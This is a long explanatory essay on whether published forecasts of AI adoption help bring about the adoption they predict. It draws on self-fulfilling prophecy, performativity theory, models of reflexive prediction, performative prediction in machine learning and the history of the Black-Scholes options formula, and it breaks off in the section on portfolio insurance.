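# Do forecasts of AI's impact shape the adoption they claim to predict?

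## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of AI adoption is an estimate of how widely organisations will use artificial intelligence by some future date, or how much they will spend on it. Consultancies, software vendors and analyst firms (companies that sell judgements about technologies and their suppliers) publish many such forecasts. In August 2025, the American analyst firm Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprise applications, the software companies use for work such as accounting and sales, would contain task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time (Gartner, 2025). An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Gartner also advised executives at software companies to settle their strategy and investments for agents within three to six months or risk losing ground to competitors.

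Suppose the share does reach 40%. Perhaps agents were useful and cheap, and Gartner foresaw what software companies would have done anyway. Or perhaps executives read that a large part of the market would have agents within sixteen months, followed the advice, and built agents they would otherwise have postponed or never built. Gartner would be right in both cases, but in the second its readers would have helped make the forecast come true by acting on it. Gartner (2026) later forecast similarly that at least 80% of governments will deploy AI agents for routine decisions by 2028, and said their chief information officers must reorganise around decision-making.

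### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a flourishing bank in 1932. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, days before payday. They have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. The rumour is false, but a bank keeps only part of its depositors' money at hand and cannot pay everyone at once. The growing queue frightens more depositors into withdrawing their money, and after two days the bank fails.

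Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that calls forth new behaviour, which in turn makes "the originally false conception come true". He thought the pattern peculiar to human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. People rarely notice the error because someone whose rumour closes a bank can point to the closure as proof of having been right. Merton called the result a "reign of error". In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. It is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy or forecast.

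His definition fits AI forecasts badly in one respect, because it requires a belief that is false at the start. An auditor could have shown on Wednesday morning that the bank was solvent, but nobody could have shown in August 2025 that the 40% forecast was false, because the outcome was still open. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, includes beliefs that are false or arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. On this wider reading, a self-fulfilling forecast is one that comes true, or closer to true, because people acted on it.

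King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace scholarly interest in self-fulfilling prophecy back to the logician John Venn in 1866 and break the effect into four elements. First, someone must treat the prediction as credible. Whatever leads them to do so, which King and Mertens call the prediction's credentials, may be evidence, the forecaster's reputation, wishful thinking, the knowledge that others rely on the figure, or the lack of any other figure. For example, a manager who has to put some number for AI into a three-year plan may well use Gartner's because they have no other. Second, someone must employ the prediction, by acting on it or at least planning with it. Third, the thing predicted must be sensitive to that employment, as a bank is to withdrawals. Fourth, the outcome must come about because of the first three elements. A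 prediction that comes true for unrelated reasons is correct but not self-fulfilling.

King and Mertens distinguish two forms of sensitivity, using the example of a teacher who has heard that a pupil will do well. If the teacher sets harder exercises and the pupil learns more, the prediction has changed the pupil, which they call substantive sensitivity. If the teacher only marks the pupil's essays more kindly, the marks go up but the pupil has learnt nothing extra, which they call interpretive sensitivity. Forecasts about AI agents are very open to interpretive sensitivity, because no natural boundary separates an assistant from an agent. A vendor can help the 40% forecast come true by relabelling last year's assistant, without writing any code. Forecasts of data centres' electricity use are much less open to it, because that use is metered.

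King and Mertens also classify prophecies by what would have happened without the prediction. A prophecy is transformative if the outcome would not otherwise have occurred. It is operative if the prediction caused the outcome but something else would have caused it anyway, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one. In a self-securing prophecy, the prediction guarantees the outcome but does not cause it. An example would be a chief executive who, after reading a forecast, would have overruled any objection to buying an AI system, but whose staff had tested the system and wanted it anyway. For AI forecasts, it is usually hard to tell whether a prophecy is transformative or operative, that is, whether the forecast created demand that would not otherwise have existed or created it a year before sales pitches would have.

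Biggs adds a condition that King and Mertens leave out of their definition. At least some of the people involved must mistakenly think that their belief reflects reality when it is producing it. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, and they know this, so Biggs counts it as a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Probably only some AI purchases meet his condition. A firm that buys because it takes the forecast for a measurement of AI's usefulness may have made this mistake, but a firm that buys because it expects its competitors to read the same forecast understands that beliefs about adoption are driving it. Both purchases help make the forecast true, which is a reason to prefer the wider definition for forecasts of adoption.

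### Performativity

Economic sociologists call much the same effect performativity, a term they took from the philosophy of language. In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin gave a radio talk on performative utterances. A bridegroom who says "I do" is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. Austin knew that the words alone are not enough. Both partners must be free to marry and an authorised person must conduct the ceremony, as MacKenzie and Bamford recall in *Counterperformativity*. In the lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin drew a sharp line between utterances that do things and utterances that state facts, then gave it up. Ortmann explains in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* that he did so because stating a fact is also doing something, such as informing or warning. Austin turned instead to the difference between what speakers do in speaking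 (make a bet, issue a warning) and what they bring about by speaking (the listener is offended, or takes an umbrella).

The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics. In 1998 he claimed that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, points out that Callon's "economics" includes not just the university subject but any activity aimed at understanding, analysing or equipping markets. A consultancy's forecast of the AI market clearly fits that definition.

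MacKenzie, who studied how a pricing theory came to fit the options market, sorted the claim into grades:

- Generic performativity means that people in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use some piece of economics.
- Effective performativity means that their use of it changes what happens.
- Barnesian performativity, which MacKenzie named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that the use makes economic life more like the description.
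- Counterperformativity means that the use makes economic life less like the description.

An executive who pastes Gartner's 40% figure into a board presentation makes the forecast performative in the generic sense, meaning that it is used, but perhaps not in any stronger sense. If the board had already decided, the slide changed nothing, and MacKenzie warns that economics in use is sometimes only "an empty gloss" on a process that would have ended the same way. MacKenzie and Bamford reserve the term "counterperformativity" for cases where using a model itself undermines it. A forecast would be counterperformative if it missed because firms believed it, rushed in unprepared and pulled out again, but not if it missed because the technology disappointed.

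MacKenzie had reasons for not simply writing "self-fulfilling prophecy", and two of them apply to AI. First, "prophecy" may suggest that the effect depends on what people believe, whereas a model built into a procedure or a piece of software can have effects even when its users doubt it or don't know it is there. A growth rate copied from a forecast into a budget template can have this kind of effect. Second, the phrase may suggest that any belief could fulfil itself. MacKenzie denied this for finance, arguing that traders who used a badly wrong formula for option prices would have lost money and dropped it. Mistaken AI purchases are probably not corrected as quickly, since a firm can take years to find out whether a software system pays off.

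Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects to borrowing Austin's word "performativity" for economics, because Austin's examples are about constitution and MacKenzie's are about causation. Saying "I promise" is itself making a promise, whereas publishing an economic model can change a market only if people learn the model, are persuaded by it and act on it. This distinction clearly applies to forecasts, since Gartner's announcement did not by itself put an agent into any application. But Mäki is objecting to the word, and he sets aside the empirical question of whether the effects occur. Ortmann would keep the word and distinguish a "reflexive" kind, in which the effects of a scientific statement reach the thing it describes and so bear on whether the statement is true. In this causal sense, performativity is the power of a statement, model or forecast to change the thing it describes.

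Mäki's chain of steps then helps show where that power can reach its limits. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 6,741 works, gives similar conditions, including the credibility and authority of the representation and the legitimacy of the people behind it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies Merton and MacKenzie directly to AI. He argues that people's reactions to AI will depend on how they interpret it as well as on what it does, and he faults several scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for leaving this out. His reasoning from social mechanisms and historical analogy makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

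### What the forecasts are about

Whether a forecast brought itself about depends on what it predicted, and reports on AI often conflate three kinds of claim. An estimate of potential gives what AI could be worth if firms adopted it to an assumed extent, so slow adoption does not refute it. An adoption forecast gives the share of firms, workers or products that will use AI by some date. A forecast of effects gives what will happen to output or jobs, which requires a view of adoption plus assumptions about what each user gains and how the rest of the economy responds.

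In August 2025, Gartner issued a release that presented the same forecast as a prediction in one copy and as something close to an upper limit in another. In the copy on the news site Al Bawaba, Gartner (2025) forecast that agentic AI "will drive" approximately 30% of enterprise application software revenue by 2035. In a copy with the same date on an Australian press-release service, Gartner called the projection a "best case scenario" and wrote "could drive".

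Belief in a forecast can do more to make some forecasts come true than others. A forecast of adoption can come true through purchases alone. A forecast of higher output also requires the tools to work, although a firm with high hopes may train its staff better and so get more out of them. A forecast of job losses can come true before any AI system does the work, because an employer who expects AI to replace junior staff may stop hiring them. An estimate of AI's potential has no date on which it comes true, but a very large one may still persuade firms to buy.

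Adoption means a firm's use of AI, and researchers can measure it as any use, intensity of use or share of investment. In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 employees, 30 use a chatbot every week, and 2% of the investment budget goes to AI. A survey that measures any use counts this firm as an adopter, just like a firm whose whole staff works with AI all day. The firm's adoption is 3% on an intensity measure such as the share of staff who use AI weekly, and 2% as a share of investment.

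Of these measures, any use is the easiest for a forecast to change, since one subscription is enough. Gartner's forecast for 80% of governments is about any use if "deploy" means that a government runs at least one agent. The 40% figure counts applications that contain agents, so it doesn't measure adoption by customers, who may never switch the agents on.

### Informed or moved

When a forecast of adoption comes true, it may have informed people of something that was already true, or it may have changed what they did. Biggs describes the same two possibilities with a teacher and a student. In one, the student has talent, which the teacher notices and which produces good results. In the other, the teacher's belief changes the teaching, which produces the results. Both cases look much the same to the teacher and the student. To tell them apart, Biggs asks what would happen if the belief were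 different and everything else stayed the same. Applied to Gartner's forecast, the test is whether fewer applications would contain agents if Gartner had published 20% instead of 40%.

Nobody can directly measure whether Gartner's forecast changed AI adoption, because everyone was given the same number. Comparing adoption before and after the forecast does not settle the question either. MacKenzie points out that when markets move towards a model after traders take it up, they may have moved for other reasons. In the case of AI, the tools themselves were changing over the same months. Experiments that give randomly chosen people different beliefs and track what follows provide better evidence. Biggs considers them the strongest proof available, and he reads their results as a lower bound on the effect, since participants half expect a trick and respond less than they would outside an experiment.

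Both explanations can also be true of one purchase. A firm may buy agents because it learns from a forecast that they already work for similar companies. The forecast influenced the firm by giving it correct information, and a sensible buyer would not object to that. It is more worrying when a firm buys only because the forecast figure was high.

A forecast's accuracy does not show whether it influenced adoption or only predicted it. King and Mertens use the phrase "errors without error signals" for self-fulfilling predictions, because people who believed the prediction see what they expected and have no reason to look for a mistake. Inaccurate forecasts are just as hard to interpret. Suppose that 25% of applications would have contained agents without a published forecast, that an analyst firm predicts 40%, and that the outcome is 33%. The forecast was seven points too high, but it also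 raised adoption by eight points. If 40% of applications would have contained agents anyway, the same forecast would have been exactly right without affecting adoption.

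## How far a forecast can move its own outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy in public, because a forecast with enough authority and reach makes people act, and their actions change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction* that Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society and set them apart from predictions about nature.

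A forecaster who corrects a forecast for the public's reaction faces an endless regress, because the public then reacts to the corrected forecast. Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on.

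### The reply of 1954

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied prices. Herbert Simon's paper studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them secret, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true.

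How far a forecast can move its own outcome depends on the response function, which gives the outcome that would follow from publishing each possible forecast. Let f be the forecast and R(f) the adoption that follows it, both as shares between 0 and 1. A forecast is stable if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f = R(f). The three economists proved that at least one stable forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes adoption jump.

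Simon's argument can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting adoption on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Adoption equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for R starts on or above the diagonal, because adoption cannot fall below 0, and ends on or below it, because adoption cannot exceed 1. If the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal at least once, and the forecast comes true wherever it does.

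To publish a forecast that comes true, a forecaster has to work out the public's reaction before publishing anything. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) rejected the philosopher Roger Buck's reading, in which the forecaster publishes one correction after another until the forecast matches what the public does. Suppose firms dislike following a crowd, so that the share adopting after a forecast f is R(f) = 0.81 − 1.5f for forecasts up to 54%, and zero for higher forecasts. If the forecaster publishes 36%, 27% adopt. Correcting the forecast to 27% leads to 40.5% adoption, correcting it to 40.5% leads to about 20%, and the swings keep getting wider. A forecast of 32.4% would have come true at the first attempt.

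### What the proof leaves out

R, the function that gives the level of adoption following each forecast, may not be continuous. For example, 55% of firms might adopt if the forecast is 50% or less, but only 45% if it is higher, because some firms then decide that the early advantage has gone. No forecast would then be correct. Only a downward jump can cause this problem. If a higher forecast never lowers adoption, a correct forecast exists whatever jumps R makes. The problem therefore doesn't arise for AI forecasts that set off a bandwagon, but it may for those that put buyers off. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct alternative. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist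 even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Even if a stable forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they would need to know all of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. That is hard to know when forecasting the use of a technology that barely existed two years earlier.

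Finally, the proof doesn't show that a forecaster would want to publish the stable forecast. A company that sells AI systems may gain more from publishing a higher forecast that turns out to be wrong.

### A market that responds in proportion

In an invented market, firms believe that 30% of their peers will adopt an AI system. Some firms buy it for their own reasons and others buy it to keep up, so actual adoption is 24% plus 0.4 percentage points for every point of believed adoption. Without a published forecast, adoption is 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 36%, which is six points higher than the firms expected.

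An analyst firm publishes a forecast f, and firms put a weight w on it. Their new belief is the weighted average of their old belief and the forecast, (1 − w) × 0.30 + w × f. If w is 1, they replace their old belief with the forecast. A forecast of 70% then produces adoption of 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.70, or 52%, which is 16 points higher than it would have been without the forecast but 18 points lower than the forecast.

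| Published forecast | Adoption if firms believe it fully (w = 1) | Adoption if firms give it half weight (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 34% |
| 40% | 40% | 38% |
| 70% | 52% | 44% |
| 100% | 64% | 50% |

If firms fully believe it, the stable forecast is 40%, since 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.40. If they give it half weight, the stable forecast is 37.5%, so the forecaster has to know how credible the forecast will be as well as how firms behave. Even the stable forecast raises adoption from 36% to 40% if firms fully believe it.

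Pass-through is the number of points adoption moves for each point by which a forecast exceeds what people already believed. It equals the weight firms put on the forecast multiplied by the slope, which is 0.4 points of adoption for each point of belief. If firms fully believe the forecast, pass-through is 0.4, so a forecast 40 points above the old belief raises adoption by 16 points. If they give it half weight, pass-through is 0.2, and the same forecast raises adoption by 8 points. Economists have since estimated both factors in experiments that gave firms forecasts and adoption figures.

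If pass-through is p, and p is not 1, a forecast misses by (1 − p) times its distance from the stable forecast. The 70% forecast is 30 points above the stable forecast of 40%, so it misses by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. A pass-through below 1 leaves some of the error, however influential the forecaster is, but the error shrinks as p approaches 1. If pass-through were 0.9 and adoption without a forecast were still 36%, a fully believed forecast of 70% would produce 72% adoption, and one of 80% would produce 81%. Anyone checking these forecasts afterwards would credit the analyst's skill rather than the forecasts' effect on adoption.

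Every forecast can come true only if the pass-through is exactly 1, so that adoption moves one point for each point the forecast moves. Before the forecast, firms must also have correctly judged how many others would adopt. In the invented market, they expected 30% when 36% would have adopted, so with a pass-through of 1 every forecast would be 6 points too low.

Pass-through can also be negative, the case that worried Morgenstern. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill because of the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a hospital model that flags patients likely to be readmitted. Staff give those patients extra care, and fewer of them return. For AI, a forecast of very high adoption might deter some firms from adopting by persuading them that skilled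 staff will become too expensive or that the competitive advantage will vanish. If pass-through were −0.5 in the invented market, the forecast of 70% would cut adoption from 36% to 16%.

These calculations assume that firms believe a forecast of 100% as readily as one of 40%, which is implausible. Suppose instead that the weight firms give a forecast falls steadily from 1 at 30%, which they already believe, to 0 at 100%. A forecast of 65% then raises adoption most. Firms give it half weight, and adoption rises by 7 points to 43%. A vendor who wants the largest effect should exaggerate, but only until the loss of credibility outweighs the effect of a higher forecast.

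### A market that can tip

In the proportional market, a single forecast has no lasting effect on adoption if firms later learn from what they see. If the analyst publishes a 70% forecast once, and each year afterwards firms expect the adoption they observed the year before, adoption goes from 52% to 44.8%, then to 41.9%, and settles at 40%. Without the forecast, it would have risen from 36% to 38.4% and also settled at 40%. The forecast brought some purchases forward and perhaps caused some that firms later regretted.

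Some markets behave differently, because a firm gains more from adopting when its rivals adopt too, a situation that economists call strategic complementarity. When few firms use a system, there are few trained workers or compatible products, and one more user hardly matters. In the middle of the range each new user makes a big difference. An S-shaped response function captures this:

R(f) = f²(3 − 2f)

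Here f is the adoption rate firms expect, and firms fully believe any published forecast. Three forecasts come true if firms believe them: 0, 50% and 100%. The 50% forecast is unstable because the curve's slope there is 1.5, so a small deviation from 50% in what firms expect produces a deviation in adoption about one and a half times as large. If firms expect 40% adoption, 35.2% adopt. If they then expect each new result to continue, adoption falls to 28.4%, then 19.7%, and keeps falling towards zero. Starting from an expected 60%, it rises to 64.8%, 71.6% and 80.3%, and continues towards 100%.

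A forecast tips this market if it raises firms' belief above 50%. Suppose firms expect 40% and an analyst publishes a forecast of 60%. If firms give the forecast a weight of w, their belief becomes 0.40 + 0.20w, which exceeds 50% only if w is above 0.5. A forecast of 70% needs a weight above one third. If firms start from 10%, a forecast of 60% needs a weight above 0.8, and even a forecast of 100% needs more than 0.44. A forecaster with modest credibility can therefore tip a market that is already near the threshold, but tipping one far below it takes a bold forecast and firms that trust it.

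Once the market has tipped, firms no longer need the forecast, because the adoption they see is enough to persuade them. This is the clearest case of a forecast creating an outcome instead of hastening it. A gloomy forecast could do the reverse, taking a market from 55% to below the threshold, after which it would collapse.

Guala (2013) argues in *Reflexivity and equilibria* that simple models with several equilibria can describe such feedback, but that the people in a market, and the theorists who study it, sometimes lack the information to find the equilibria and tipping points. Nobody has measured how AI adoption responds to forecasts. If an analyst firm's forecast tipped a market, the firm and its critics would probably not know.

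In Palacio-Vera's model, whether a public forecast can be correct depends partly on the mix of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Both revise their expectations when these turn out to be wrong. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. With a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. Firms that buy AI to keep up with rivals are trackers, but firms that buy it because it cuts their invoicing costs are neither trackers nor hermits. The more such firms there are, the less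 a forecast can change adoption.

### Learning and steering

Computer scientists took up the problem in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced a framework called performative prediction. It covers cases where deploying a model changes the data the model is meant to predict. If a video platform predicts that a viewer will like a video, for example, it also shows them that video, which makes a click more likely. Standard machine learning treats the data as fixed, but this framework uses a "distribution map", which gives the data that would follow from each model a firm might deploy. The map extends the response function from one public number to separate predictions about many people.

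The framework distinguishes two standards for a model, which are equivalent when predictions don't influence outcomes. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from its use. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. A firm that checks its stable model against current data will find no model that does better, even if another would have predicted far better once people had responded to it.

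A forecaster can therefore be accurate by learning, which means predicting well under current conditions, or by steering, which means moving conditions towards the prediction. Both effects can be calculated exactly in the invented market with the proportional response. Adoption would be 36% without a forecast, so a forecast of 70% is 34 points off under current conditions. Publishing it steers adoption 16 points towards the forecast, leaving an error of 18 points. A forecast of 36% matches current conditions exactly, but publishing it raises adoption to 38.4%, so it is wrong by 2.4 points. The stable forecast of 40% starts 4 points off, and publishing it raises adoption to 40%.

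In the S-shaped market, a forecaster with complete credibility could publish a forecast of either 0% or 100% adoption and be exactly right, without having learnt anything about the technology.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returned to the question of 1954 and added two results. The encouraging one is that forecasters can find valid forecasts efficiently, whereas the earlier work had proved only that they exist. In Perdomo's method, the forecaster publishes predictions in sequence, observes the outcomes and corrects for accumulated errors. The final rule is chosen at random from those used along the way. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations roughly halve it. The method works however jagged R is, provided that outcomes stay within known limits.

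The forecasts are valid in the sense that they are calibrated, so among cases given a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time. This can hold within many subgroups at once. But Perdomo's second result is that calibrated forecasts can still have the largest possible error. To adapt his example, suppose a firm may or may not buy an AI agent. If the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance is one percentage point above the forecast; if it is higher, the true chance is one point below. No single forecast is correct. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and just above 50% is right on average, but the purchase remains a coin toss. The average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of 0% would be followed by a purchase only 1% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01, and a forecast of 100% does equally well.

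A forecaster who cares only about accuracy should therefore declare that the firm will certainly buy, or certainly won't, and rely mostly on the declaration to bring that outcome about. But accuracy doesn't show which outcome would be better for the firm. Perdomo concludes that forecasters in such settings have to consider which outcomes they are steering people toward, as well as whether their forecasts are accurate.

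His algorithm is less useful for AI market forecasts than for predictions about pupils or patients. A school system makes thousands of predictions a year and sees the results, whereas a forecast of adoption in 2030 has only one outcome, and the technology and its readers will have changed by the time anyone knows it.

Another approach is to remove the forecast's influence instead of allowing for it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes forecasting an outcome given a particular reaction to the forecast, such as Covid-19 cases if policy makers do, or do not, impose social distancing. Because the reaction is fixed in advance, the forecast can't change the outcome through it. The method suits forecasts of AI's effects, such as output if 40% of firms adopt it, but does little for forecasts of adoption, where the reaction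 and the outcome are nearly the same thing. It also fails if the forecast can affect the outcome in another way, such as by raising hopes that lead firms to train their staff more.

### Performative power

Morgenstern already saw that one dominant forecaster would have more influence than several competing ones. Performative power, a measure that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe in their survey, makes the idea precise. For each action open to a firm, it considers how far each person's behaviour would change, averaged over everyone. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. A firm needs some performative power to steer people's behaviour rather than only learn about it.

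The effect of any single action is a lower bound on how much a firm can influence outcomes, so investigators need not test every action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an online experiment in which consistently ranking the top search result lower cut its traffic by as much as 66%. They combine this with assumptions about how much of a shopping site's traffic comes through Google and how often the site ranks near the top, and conclude that Google could influence about 30% of the site's visits.

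The same measure applies to the invented market. If firms completely believe any figure an analyst gives, the most extreme forecast, 100%, raises adoption from 36% to 64%, so the analyst's performative power is 28 points. If firms give the forecast a weight of 0.25, that power is 7 points.

Competition among forecasters does not necessarily reduce their combined influence. In the model Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, two platforms with perfectly interchangeable services are enough to bring performative power to zero, because users can leave. But readers of AI forecasts can follow several forecasters at once, and similar figures may look like independent confirmation. Suppose four analyst firms each receive a quarter of the weight. Each could move adoption by at most 7 points alone, but if all four publish 100%, together they move it by the full 28.

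## The options market, where a theory came to fit by being used

The best-documented case of a theory changing the market it described is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for the price of stock options. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003), a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, made the case famous. MacKenzie and Millo argue that the formula succeeded because markets changed to suit its assumptions and traders used it in arbitrage, not because it had captured price patterns that already existed. Scholars of machine learning still cite it, and *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) calls it the "canonical demonstration" of performativity.

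The formula predicts how the prices of different options should relate to each other, and economists can check that on any trading day, whereas Gartner's 40% is a forecast with a target date. Economists therefore have a record of how well the formula fitted prices before traders used it, while they used it and after a crash. No AI forecast has a record like this.

### What the formula predicts

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, up to a certain date. A put option gives the right to sell. Suppose a share costs $100 and a call with a strike of $100 runs for three months. If the share ends at $112, the holder buys it for $100 and is $12 better off, before subtracting the price of the option. If it ends at $95, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only that price.

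The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes worked out what such an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton, a son of the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, reached the same equation by a different route. Merton's reasoning is the easier to follow. The seller of a call can buy a fraction of a share, partly with borrowed money, and keep adjusting that fraction as the share price moves, so that the holding pays out exactly what the call does. If the call cost more than this holding, anyone could sell the call, run the holding and keep the difference without risk. Trading of this kind, which exploits price differences at little or no risk, is called arbitrage. The call must therefore cost what the holding costs:

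C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the price of the call, S the share price, K the strike, r the interest rate on a riskless loan and T the time left in years. N(x) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below x, and N(d₁) is the fraction of a share the seller should hold. The formula does not use anyone's opinion on whether the share will rise. σ is the share's volatility, or how widely its price fluctuates over a year. Traders can look up the other four inputs, but they have to estimate volatility because the option's price depends on how much the share will fluctuate before the option expires.

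If the interest rate is zero and volatility is 30%, the call in the example should cost $5.98. At 20% it should cost $3.99. The calculation also works backwards, so a call that trades at $5.98 has an "implied volatility" of 30%. Economists can therefore test the formula without estimating volatility. Options on the same share that expire on the same day depend on the same future fluctuations, so they should have the same implied volatility whatever their strikes. A second call with a strike of $110 passes the test if it trades at $2.50, which also implies 30%. If it trades at $1.68, it implies 25%, and the formula has failed, because a share can't have two volatilities over the same three months.

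### Poor fit, close fit and the skew

Black and Scholes first tested the formula on the diaries of a broker in New York, where options traded in a small, informal market. According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), the formula fit only approximately, and sellers generally got higher prices than it justified. Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, found that prices on the Chicago exchange, which opened on 26 April 1973, were at first even further from the formula than New York prices had been.

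By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies in Chicago had become too small to matter economically. The economist Mark Rubinstein ran the most thorough tests, using the exchange's transaction records from 1976 to 1978, and found a fit that MacKenzie calls good by the standards of social science. The fit was even better for options on stock-market indices, which exchanges introduced in the early 1980s.

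Rubinstein had cleaned the prices first. In one example, Polaroid shares stayed at $37.50 while the same call option traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50, a spread of about 7%. Rubinstein therefore used weighted averages and dropped every trade in the first and last 1,000 seconds of the day. MacKenzie considers this sensible, since Rubinstein had been an options trader and knew which trades were odd. But the close fit applies to averages from the calmer part of the day.

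The fit ended with the crash of 19 October 1987. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, and futures on the S&P 500 index, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a set price on a set date, fell 29%. The formula rests on the assumption that changes in the logarithms of share prices follow a bell curve. With volatility at 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3%, so a fall of 29% is more than twenty times the usual size. On that assumption, the economists Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein put the probability of such a fall at 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

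When Rubinstein repeated the tests after the crash, options on the same index with the same expiry date no longer had the same implied volatility. Options that pay out in a steep fall had become more expensive relative to the others. Traders call this pattern the volatility skew, and it has lasted. It partly corrects for the possibility of a crash, but Jackwerth found the skew too large to be explained by this alone. MacKenzie tentatively suggests that it is also a collective defence by the firms that keep options markets running. The crash nearly caused a chain of bankruptcies among them, and they now charge more to insure others against another one.

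### How the formula got into prices

Black sold traders paper sheets of theoretical option prices, so they could use the formula on the crowded exchange floor even if they couldn't calculate it. Texas Instruments later advertised a calculator for it in the *Wall Street Journal*.

In a strategy called spreading, the traders used the sheets to find options that were cheap or expensive relative to each other. In the example above, the call with the $100 strike implies a volatility of 30% and the call with the $110 strike implies 25%. A trader who trusts the formula sells the expensive call and buys about two of the cheap ones for each one sold, so that gains and losses from small movements in the share price roughly cancel out. The trader profits if the two prices come back into line. The trade itself helps to bring them into line, because selling pushes one price down and buying pushes the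 other up. This is the best evidence for performativity in this case, because spreaders were removing the differences in implied volatility that Rubinstein was measuring.

Regulators also changed the rules of trading because of the formula. Black and Scholes had assumed that investors could borrow the full price of a share at the riskless rate, trade without commission and sell borrowed shares without penalty. In 1973, commissions were high, and stock lenders kept the proceeds when borrowed shares were sold and passed on little or none of the interest. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later let the exchange's market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, finance their hedges entirely with borrowed money as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the fraction given by the formula. MacKenzie calls this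 "a delightfully direct loop of performativity", because regulators used the model to make one of its assumptions come true.

Large banks also brought their own trading closer to the theory's assumptions by using it. A bank with thousands of options on its books can use the theory to work out which risks cancel out, then pay to hedge only the rest. Its trading costs per option therefore fall towards zero, the level Black and Scholes had assumed.

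Finally, the theory made options respectable. Illinois had outlawed them in 1874, and many people still regarded them as gambling. In a newspaper column that the site Today in the Markets reposted, MacKenzie reports that when the Chicago Board of Trade proposed the exchange, a Securities and Exchange Commission official compared options to marijuana and thalidomide. Burton Rissman, the exchange's former counsel, told MacKenzie that Black-Scholes "was really what enabled the exchange to thrive", because it shifted the discussion from gambling to efficient pricing. One lawyer's recollection a quarter of a century later is weak evidence of what moved the regulators, and Rissman presented it as a judgement. The formula's academic prestige can't have helped much at the start, because the *Journal of Political Economy* had initially rejected Black and Scholes's paper as too specialised and published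 it only in the month after the exchange opened.

### Portfolio insurance

In the 1980s fund managers began to use the theory to protect whole portfolios. A fund that wants a floor under the value of its shares could buy a put option on them. With portfolio insurance, the fund instead imitates the put by selling index futures, a position that gains when the market falls. The formula gives the amount to sell at each price.

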